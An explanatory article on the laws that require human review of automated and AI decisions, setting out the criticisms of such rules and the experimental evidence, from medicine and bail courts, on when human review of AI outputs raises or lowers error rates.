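# The case against mandatory human-in-the-loop rules for AI, and the replies

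## What human-in-the-loop rules require, and what is said against them

A human-in-the-loop rule is a legal requirement that a person review, approve or be able to override what an automated system does. Such rules have spread since the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and they now appear in privacy statutes, AI laws and the regulation of specific industries such as health insurance.

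In 2026, Washington State's legislature passed a human-in-the-loop rule requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a patient a health benefit. Khan (2026) reports in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* that unions and labour advocates regard such rules as a vital protection, while sceptical researchers have called the idea "procedural theater".

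A human-in-the-loop rule puts a person, the reviewer, in place. Reviewers override the system when they replace its output with their own judgement. Much of the dispute is about how often reviewers do this and whether they are right when they do.

### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A person on the loop watches the system act and can step in. A person over the loop sets the goals and limits beforehand and later reviews the overall results rather than individual decisions.

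Suppose an insurer uses software to judge claims. With a doctor in the loop, no denial goes out until the doctor has read the file and signed. With a doctor on the loop, the software sends denials automatically while the doctor monitors them, withdraws some and can halt the system. A medical director over the loop decides which treatments the software may deny at all, and checks every quarter how many denials were reversed on appeal. The cost of having a doctor sign grows with every claim. Monitoring is limited by how closely the doctor pays attention, and the director's oversight by the quality of the data on results.

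Writers use the term "human in the loop" in different ways. In *Humans in the Loop*, three American law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), define it as anyone involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. Their definition includes many people whom other writers would describe as "on the loop". It also deliberately includes people who do the job badly, because laws regularly put a person in the loop without making sure that the person can achieve anything. They still think the definition is a poor basis for regulation, since it focuses lawmakers on one individual rather than on the people who designed, bought and installed the system.

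The term "human-in-the-loop rule" covers both laws that require a person to approve each decision and laws that require only that a person have the power to intervene. The most literal kind is the human-presence rule, which requires a person to be physically there, such as a safety operator in a driverless truck.

### "Solely", discretion, "meaningful"

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the best starting point for learning what officials have written. Green, a University of Michigan scholar, gathered 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about controversial risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He found them through news, scholarship and searches for recent legislation, so the proportions describe his collection, not the world's laws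 as a whole.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The GDPR is the model, and countries including Argentina, Kenya and South Africa have followed it. Twelve of these laws and bills also let people ask for a human to review an automated decision they have received. The restriction applies only when no person is involved, and Green sees two weaknesses in that. First, an agency can avoid the restriction by adding an employee who rubber-stamps outputs, approving them without real scrutiny. Second, the government decisions that cause the most public anger, such as those in courts and child protection, usually involved a person already.

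Fourteen documents call for a human to keep discretion. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases. Only one of the fourteen is an enacted law. Ten concern the risk-scoring tools, and these use the official's freedom to disagree to reassure the public. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores reports of child neglect by computer, stressed that its supervisors had full discretion over which reports to pursue. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because the judge decided how much weight to give them.

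The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. A 2020 Washington State law requires meaningful human review of high-impact decisions that rest on facial recognition, and European guidance on the GDPR excludes token gestures. None of the seven defines the term precisely, but Green finds three recurring elements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to override the system, understand how it reaches its output, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output alone. The third element guards against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough independent checking.

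### What the main laws ask for

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. It covers a loan refusal that no employee looks at. It doesn't cover a film recommendation, because the effect is too small, or a loan refusal that a clerk signs after reading the file, because the decision isn't solely automated. If the clerk signs without reading the file, the article's wording is open to argument, but the data protection authorities' guidance treats the decision as solely automated.

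*Data protection and electronic privacy reform*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the three exceptions to this right in the version the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU. An organisation could fully automate a significant decision if this was necessary for a contract with the person, if the law required or authorised it, or if the person consented.

Britain has since replaced its Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Article 22A moves the idea of meaningfulness from guidance into statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Article 22B still restricts decisions that use especially sensitive personal data, such as health records. For significant automated decisions generally, Article 22C requires organisations to inform people about the decision and let them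 make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State decide by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

These articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime built on safeguards. In practice, a British lender may now let software refuse applicants without a person checking the decision first, provided that applicants who ask can have a person review the refusal afterwards. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

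The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes another approach again. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a class that includes software for hiring, credit, policing and border control, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The people who do the overseeing must be in a position, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

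- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, through a stop button or something similar.

Most of these requirements describe a person on the loop, and none obliges anyone to approve each decision. Article 14 requires this approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

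The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has the other half of the duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly answers McClune's complaint in *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) that nobody says exactly who this person is or how a company should comply. But the Act doesn't set out how to measure those qualities. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues more carefully that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto go further in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), objecting that Article 14 presumes almost superhuman abilities in the overseer.

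No court or regulator has yet had to settle any of this, because the duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, it moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety law already regulates, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The legislators' stated reason was that late technical standards and national enforcement bodies had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Until the duties apply, evidence on how Article 14 works in practice has to come from other rules and from experiments.

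In the United States, human-in-the-loop rules are coming from state legislatures, one sector at a time. In health insurance, Washington has its physician-review law, and a 2025 Texas law bans outright the use of algorithms to deny benefits. In therapy, a 2026 Rhode Island law lets AI support mental healthcare but not replace therapeutic functions. In employment, California's SB 947 would let employers use algorithmic recommendations only as an aid in hiring, firing and promotion, and would require the human reviewer to compile independent evidence about the worker. It was still a bill when Khan published the survey in August 2026.

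The wording varies considerably from state to state. Lawmakers have asked for "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" and "intervention", mostly without saying how these differ. Some bills would let a business stop disclosing that AI produced a healthcare document if a human has looked it over. Khan, who on the whole favours these laws, warns that a cursory review can then become a way to avoid disclosure.

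### What the person is for

A rule that only calls for a human doesn't specify what the human should accomplish, and critics and defenders often have different roles in mind. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that lawmakers may want the person to play.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | A doctor sets aside a risk estimate that assumes a transfusion, because the patient refuses blood |
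| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | A pilot takes the controls from a faulty autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can understand and answer | A judge explains the length of a sentence |
| Dignitary | Make sure that a person decides about a person | An official hears an applicant before refusing a benefit |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A physician who consults advisory software answers for the diagnosis |
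| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something | An employee ticks a box on a compliance form |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader must approve each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | A professional body insists that AI may only assist its members |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who use it | A clerk explains a result to a customer |

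Only the corrective role is mainly about getting more decisions right. A legislature can rationally want some of the other roles even if they reduce accuracy. But legislators rarely write down which role they have in mind, and without that nobody can tell whether a rule has worked.

Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused claimants of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of its accusations to be wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human had reviewed the case. The comparison is rough, since the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest to begin with, but it suggests that review reduces error. Even so, a process that is wrong 44 percent of the time fails to protect people from false accusations of fraud. Michigan settled a class action by promising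 to involve a human in every fraud determination.

### Four charges and two replies

The criticism that follows is directed at legal requirements for human review. If a hospital gets better diagnoses from radiologists and software together, critics of mandates do not object to it keeping its radiologists. A mandate changes behaviour only where a firm would otherwise have dropped the reviewer or used one differently. Critics infer that the law compels review just where it is least useful. Defenders answer that a firm may drop a useful reviewer because it saves the salary while patients or claimants bear the harm from mistakes.

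**Added error.** A human reviewer can make a good system worse by overriding correct decisions, and may not catch a bad system's mistakes if they trust it too much. Crootof and colleagues say policymakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers assume that combining humans and machines gives the best of both, but the combination creates new failures, especially when control passes from one to the other. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen known crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software switched itself off less than a second before impact, leaving the driver nominally in control.

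**Delay.** People are slower than software, and in some fields speed is the whole value of the system. In high-frequency trading and automated cyber defence, firms tend to leave humans out when no rule requires them. Requiring a human would change what these systems can do, and in cyber defence the attacker would not be bound by the rule. Some legislators want the delay, which is why friction is one of the nine roles.

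Another objection is that these rules protect incumbents, the established firms and professions that new entrants would compete with. If the law requires a physician or a driver to be there, the entrant has to pay for one, and the saving that made it a competitor shrinks or disappears. Bills to keep a person aboard driverless vehicles are the most open example. Supporters do not always hide the motive. Protection against job loss is a large part of what unions want from these rules, and the American Medical Association prefers the phrase "augmented intelligence", which presents AI as an assistant to doctors. But a self-interested backer can still be right about safety, so the objection needs evidence about what a given rule does, not just who supports it.

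**Legitimation** occurs when required human review makes a flawed system look acceptable to lawmakers, courts or the public. It is the core of Green's argument and the objection most likely to persuade people who distrust AI, because it implies that a human-in-the-loop rule may allow a system that should not be used at all.

These critics agree that the mandate is a bad instrument but disagree about what should replace it. Those who say it causes delay usually want more automation, sooner, while those who say it legitimizes automated systems usually want less.

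One of defenders' two main replies is that human review provides accountability. This includes answerability, meaning that an identifiable person or body must explain and justify a decision and face consequences for it, and contestability, meaning that an affected person can challenge a decision and have it changed. Neither depends on the reviewer being more accurate than the machine. Someone refused a benefit has reason to want an official who must explain the refusal and can be proved wrong, even if that official errs as often as the software would. The weakness of this reply is that a law can make a reviewer responsible without giving them any power over the outcome, so that they take the blame for a failure others caused.

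The other reply is that human oversight preserves the capacity to correct a system. Tests made before a system goes into use cover the failures its makers thought of. A person who is present, practised and entitled to stop the system may notice a failure they did not think of, and an organisation that has kept such people can go back to doing the work by hand. This corresponds to the resilience role, which has to be judged by rare events rather than average accuracy. Its conditions are also demanding. The pilots of the Boeing 737 Max were in the cockpit and had the authority to act when its automated flight-control system, MCAS, malfunctioned. But Boeing had misled the US aviation regulator about MCAS, and the pilots' training materials did not contain adequate information about it.

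## When a human check raises the error rate

Arithmetic can settle only one of the four objections to human-in-the-loop rules, the claim that they add errors, and only once someone has measured how accurate the reviewers are. Whether a human check adds errors depends on the reviewer's skill and the system's own accuracy, and lawmakers rarely know either when they write the rule.

### The break-even point

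Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. The errors that remain are the ones the reviewer failed to correct, e(1 − d), plus the new ones the reviewer introduced, (1 − e)f:

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, which means that e × d must exceed (1 − e) × f.

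Take a reviewer who corrects 60% of the system's mistakes and spoils 3% of its correct outputs. The numbers are illustrative, but they don't describe a careless person. Here is what that reviewer does to 1,000 decisions by systems of different quality:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 27 | 67 (6.7%) |
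| 4.8% | 48 | 29 | 29 | 48 (4.8%) |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 29 | 37 (3.74%) |
| 0.5% | 5 | 3 | 30 | 32 (3.2%) |

The two effects cancel when e equals f/(d + f), here 0.03/0.63, or about 4.8%. However good the system becomes, the error rate after review never drops below 3%, because even when almost every output is right, the reviewer makes 3% of those wrong.

A rule can therefore start out useful and become harmful even if the rule itself doesn't change. If a legislature requires review of a system with a 10% error rate, errors fall by a third. If the vendor then ships an update with a 2% error rate, the same review nearly doubles the errors. Something close to this has happened with medical advice. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that on a test called HealthBench, doctors could improve the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models by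 editing them. By April 2025, the newer models outscored the doctors, and editing no longer improved the answers.

The rates at which the reviewer corrects errors and spoils correct outputs also change as the system improves. Professional inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues from this that verifying a very accurate system can become more expensive. If our reviewer's correction rate drops from 60% to 30% because mistakes have become rare, the break-even point rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. Automation bias also lowers the correction rate, but a reviewer who trusts the system more will spoil fewer correct outputs. A reviewer who approves everything corrects nothing and spoils nothing, so the rule adds a salary without changing accuracy.

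Suppose a reviewer decides every yes-or-no case without using the system's output, and is equally likely to be right whatever that output was. Review then helps only if the reviewer makes fewer errors than the system. A less accurate reviewer can still reduce errors, but only by telling the system's wrong outputs from its right ones. That gets harder as the system improves. If the system's error rate is 2%, the reviewer must be 49 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one just to keep the error rate from rising.

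An agency could run a simpler test without knowing any of these rates. It could check whether overrides correct more errors than they introduce, as they must for human review to lower the error rate.

Human review can be limited to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose a system with a 2% error rate marks 100 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and those 100 include 12 of its 20 errors. If our reviewer checks only those 100, about seven errors disappear and about three new ones appear, so the total falls from 20 to about 15. Checking all 1,000 would have raised it to 37. Selective review depends on the system being less accurate where it is less confident, which somebody has to verify. Review on request, as under Britain's Article 22C, can also help select cases with errors if people who were wrongly refused are more likely to contest the decision.

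### Counting harm instead of errors

So far every error has counted the same, but in practice some errors are worse than others. Washington State's law on health benefits, for example, sends only denials to a physician. The physician can therefore change the outcome in only two ways, by restoring a benefit that the software wrongly denied or by granting one that the plan rightly refused.

If a system issues 1,000 denials and 2% are wrong, 20 claims are wrongly denied. The physician restores 12 of them but also approves 29 claims that should have been denied, so the number of errors rises from 20 to 37. But if a wrongful denial does ten times as much harm as a wrongful payment, review reduces the total harm from 200 units to 109, with 80 from the eight remaining wrongful denials and 29 from the wrongful payments. Review reduces total harm whenever a wrongful denial is more than about 2.4 times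 as harmful as a wrongful payment.

A human check can also lower the error rate while increasing harm. Suppose screening software flags 1,000 scans as suspicious and is wrong about 100 of them. A reviewer clears 60 of the false alarms but also dismisses 27 real tumours, so mistakes fall from 100 to 67. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed tumour as five, total harm rises from 100 units to 175.

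So a defender of a human-in-the-loop rule can accept every number in the first table and still be right, but needs to show which errors the reviewer removes and which the reviewer adds. This is much easier to show when the rule lets the reviewer act in one direction only, as with denials.

The reviewer's time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) states that review lowers the expected loss only if the probability that an output is wrong exceeds the error rate after review plus the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. At a 10% error rate, our reviewer prevents 3.3 errors in every 100 checks. If each check costs $10, preventing one error costs about $300, so review is worthwhile only where an error would cost more than that. The condition also implies that no single confidence threshold suits decisions with different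 stakes.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI model the role of reviewer and put such prices in its instructions. At those prices, checking every line of a draft was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. When the model was told the true error rate, it checked almost nothing at low rates and almost everything at high ones, switching near the break-even point. A statute that requires a check of every output prevents reviewers from making that choice.

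### What experiments on people and AI have found

The largest body of evidence on d and f is indirect and comes from experiments that measured how well people, AI and the two together did the same task. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments, comparing the combination with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. They used Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

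On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but clearly better than people working without AI (g = 0.64). People who argue about human review often cite only one of these results.

The results differ in two large ways that the average does not show. In decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, the combination performed worse (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, where people produced open-ended work such as a text or an image, it performed better (g = 0.19). That gain is based on 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Legal review is nearly always a decision task, with options such as grant or refuse, or flag or clear.

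It mattered more whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI did better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). One team in the sample ran the same design on different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%, four points below the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%, 17 points above the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

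Comparing human review of AI with "the better of the two" working alone is too strict a standard for a legal rule, because a mandate matters mainly where a firm would otherwise use the AI alone. Where people are stronger than the AI, review improves on the AI alone by more than the pooled comparison shows. Where the AI is stronger, the pooled comparison already uses the AI alone as its baseline, and review lowers performance by about half a standard deviation.

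It is less clear how far this applies to law. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so nearly all predate the current kind of AI, and most were not set up as legal review. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which resembles review. But the participants were often crowdworkers or students, and they did not have to justify a result to the person affected. The results also varied greatly between experiments.

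In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee objects that people insist on human involvement in high-stakes settings because they worry about rare errors in unusual cases, which average performance does not capture. Vaccaro and colleagues accept in the published paper that if people reduce the number of rare but very serious errors, including them may be worthwhile even where the AI is more accurate on average.

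*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) answers the worry about old data by using a pipeline of AI agents to find new experiments on generative AI and add them to the pool. By October 2026 the pool held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone, so the negative result rests on a small part of the data. Removing the outliers shrinks the negative effect to −0.20. People and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the whole. A rule that requires a person to review the AI's complete decision prescribes the kind of arrangement that did worse.

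Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the pessimism comes partly from how researchers run these experiments. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session, no practice, a median of 30 cases, and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten studies gave feedback. In those, the human and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and in the rest they tended to do worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

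The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its outputs. With explanations and feedback the estimate was 0.30; with explanations and no feedback it was −0.31. An explanation seems to help mainly when people can find out whether they were right to trust it. The evidence is correlational, since no study in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and only 24 effect sizes involved both explanations and feedback. Still, feedback is something a human-in-the-loop rule could require and usually doesn't. But it is hard to provide in the settings that lawmakers care about. For example, a loan officer who upholds a refusal never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

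### Why two good judges can make a bad pair

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that combining human reviewers with a machine would be risky even if the reviewers had no biases. They assume that each party gives a probability and is calibrated, so that, for example, exactly 90% of the cases it rates at 90% turn out positive. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or going with whoever is more confident.

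The theorem requires only that a strategy never do worse than the less accurate party, whatever the situation. Peng and colleagues show that any strategy meeting even this low standard must always follow the same party, except where another party is completely certain.

A made-up example shows why. A doctor and a piece of software each estimate the chance that 105 patients are ill.

| Number of patients | Doctor's estimate | Software's estimate | Truth |
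|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 90% | 90% | All ill |
| 9 | 90% | 40% | All healthy |
| 9 | 40% | 90% | All healthy |
| 6 | 40% | 40% | All ill |

The doctor and the software are both calibrated. The doctor rates 90 patients at 90%, and 81 of them are ill; she rates 15 at 40%, and six are ill. The same holds for the software. Working alone, each makes 15 mistakes. If they go with the more confident party or average the two estimates, they diagnose illness in all 18 cases where they disagree, and make 24 mistakes.

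The doctor's 90% is right on average across all her patients, but it is no guide to the patients about whom the software disagrees with her. Calibration describes how often each is right separately, so it can't show which is right when they differ. Someone who had kept a record of past disagreements would have noticed that these patients were always healthy, and would have made only six mistakes.

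This theorem shows that no fixed way of combining two judgements is safe in every situation without further knowledge, not that human review usually makes things worse. Peng and colleagues suggest that the practical way to get that knowledge is to learn from data how the two parties' errors overlap. A statute that requires a reviewer to consider the system's output along with all other relevant information does not provide that knowledge.

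The exception for complete certainty describes a sensible kind of review, in which one party decides by default and the other steps in only to fix obvious mistakes, such as a record that belongs to a different patient. This reviewer corrects few errors but spoils very few correct outputs. Someone who catches only 10% of the system's errors and spoils one correct output in a thousand breaks even when the system's error rate is about 1%, compared with 4.8% for the more active reviewer.

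### Doctors, AI and both

The best experiments on trained professionals come from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, and judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

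The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their readings when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worsened them when the AI was unsure. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy, so they had useful information of their own but combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

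Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. They also treated it as independent, although both readings came from the same X-ray, so they could count the same shadow twice. About half of the radiologists did better with the AI's help.

The researchers then worked out who should read which case, given the cost of a radiologist's time and of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss costs a great deal, people should be involved in about half of the cases, and in most of those they should read the X-ray without seeing the AI's prediction. Having a person review the AI's answer, as human-in-the-loop rules usually imply, was rarely the best arrangement. When misses were expensive, full automation wasn't best either, because people did better than the AI on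 the cases where it was unsure.

Others have drawn the same practical conclusion. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro recommends leaving some tasks entirely to people and others entirely to AI. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol urge dividing work between radiologists and AI. The AI in the radiology experiment was an image classifier whose only input was the X-ray, and Agarwal and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for generative AI.

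Early trials with language models showed a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

Better-designed cooperation closed much of that gap. In the trial of 70 clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate*, the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians reached 85% accuracy when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using the usual resources. The AI alone reached 90%, but its lead over the two cooperative arrangements was not statistically significant. This is a fairly good result for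 defenders of review, because although the clinicians may have lowered accuracy, the trial did not establish that they did.

The most recent of these experiments, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since extended), uses a test built from real requests for specialist advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much harm they would do or prevent, with a severe error counting 24 times as much as a mild one. The researchers randomly assigned cases to 101 American generalist physicians, who wrote treatment plans with or without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone.

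This was mostly because the physicians often left appropriate steps that the AI had suggested out of their final plans. If they had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own, the merged plans would have been better than either the physicians' or the AI's, so the physicians did contribute something that the AI lacked. Most of them exchanged one or two messages with the AI and then wrote their own plans. A reviewer who starts from the AI's complete plan and may only add to it or strike out what is clearly wrong might do better, but the study didn't test that.

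In the same study, the share of cases where the AI's advice could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the model. If human review raises the error rate of models below 4.8% and lowers it for those above, a rule requiring review for all of these models would make the best ones worse and the worst ones much better. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a reviewer checking the written advice can easily miss.

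Some experiments do show doctors and AI gaining from each other. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses after AI advice, depending on the physician. Bad advice sometimes led them to abandon a correct diagnosis, but every attending physician made more corrections than harmful switches. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% of those without it.

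Both gains are over unaided doctors, so they don't settle whether a doctor's check improves on the AI working alone.

Reviewers can also be AI models. Wu and colleagues had models check one another's plans, and the checks reduced harm most reliably when a strong model made the final decision. Models from different companies caught more of each other's mistakes than models from the same company did, probably because their errors overlapped less. But a carelessly chosen chain of reviewers could make the plans worse.

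## How reviewers behave: approving too readily and overriding badly

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a correct one. The rates of both errors depend on how much time the reviewer has and what else they know about the case, but the break-even formula treats these rates as fixed.

Reviewers' errors also depend on the kind of task. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) observes that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an engine has failed. Researchers have mostly studied the opposite habit, algorithm aversion, in forecasting, such as predicting whether a defendant will come to court. People with this habit ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes. Nobody can forecast such behaviour reliably, so even the best available system is often visibly wrong,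 and people give up on it when they would do better to follow it.

### Accepting what the machine says

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour the software left unmarked. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, a doctor might order a biopsy of a shadow the software marked, even though earlier scans show it hasn't changed in years. A law that sends only flagged cases to a reviewer can't prevent errors of omission, because nobody looks at the cases the software passes over.

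Rare faults make it hard to stay alert. Suppose an official checks 200 automated decisions a day and one is wrong. For the other 199, careful reading leads to the same signature as a quick glance. If the official starts glancing, nothing seems to go wrong, because the person affected may not complain for months, or ever. Motivation doesn't fully solve this. Pilots have every reason to want to notice a fault, yet De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on pilots in highly automated cockpits who relied on the automated cues instead of actively looking for information.

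Short deadlines make these problems worse. In design workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades on 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops did not measure how many wrong grades the participants caught, but the task closely resembles the work created by a law that requires a person to review every output and leaves the staffing to the employer.

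In experiments described in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) found that people relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong answers, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. He adds that in an office with productivity targets, it can be rational for an employee to go along with the system, since questioning it takes time that nobody rewards.

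Live facial recognition puts police officers in an especially weak position to judge whether a match is correct. The software compares passers-by on camera with a watchlist, and when it reports a match, an officer has to decide from the images whether to stop the person. Green includes policing among the fields where government algorithms have had notably high error rates, citing work by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who studied the technology's use in London. The officer usually can't confirm a doubtful match without stopping the person and asking who they are, and a wrongful stop is one of the harms the review is meant to prevent.

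The EU's AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this is enough to counter it. The bias has technical, psychological and social causes that reinforce one another, and awareness addresses only some of them. The duty also falls on the company that develops the system, whereas the bias arises at the organisation that uses it, which sets the workload. Finally, the duty is hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too heavily on the system requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody can know that.

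### Judges who overrule risk scores

The most detailed evidence on bad overrides comes from bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm added up points for factors such as age and past convictions to estimate the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, then recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention, or 18% overall.

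Bail is a good place to study overrides because the law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so there is a clear standard for a good decision. But nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Because cases reach judges more or less at random, Angelova and colleagues could use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate roughly how similar defendants would have behaved if a stricter judge had released them. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those it scored as lowest risk, so that judges weren't penalized just for being more lenient or more severe than the algorithm.

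At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% would have done as well or better by overriding it at random.

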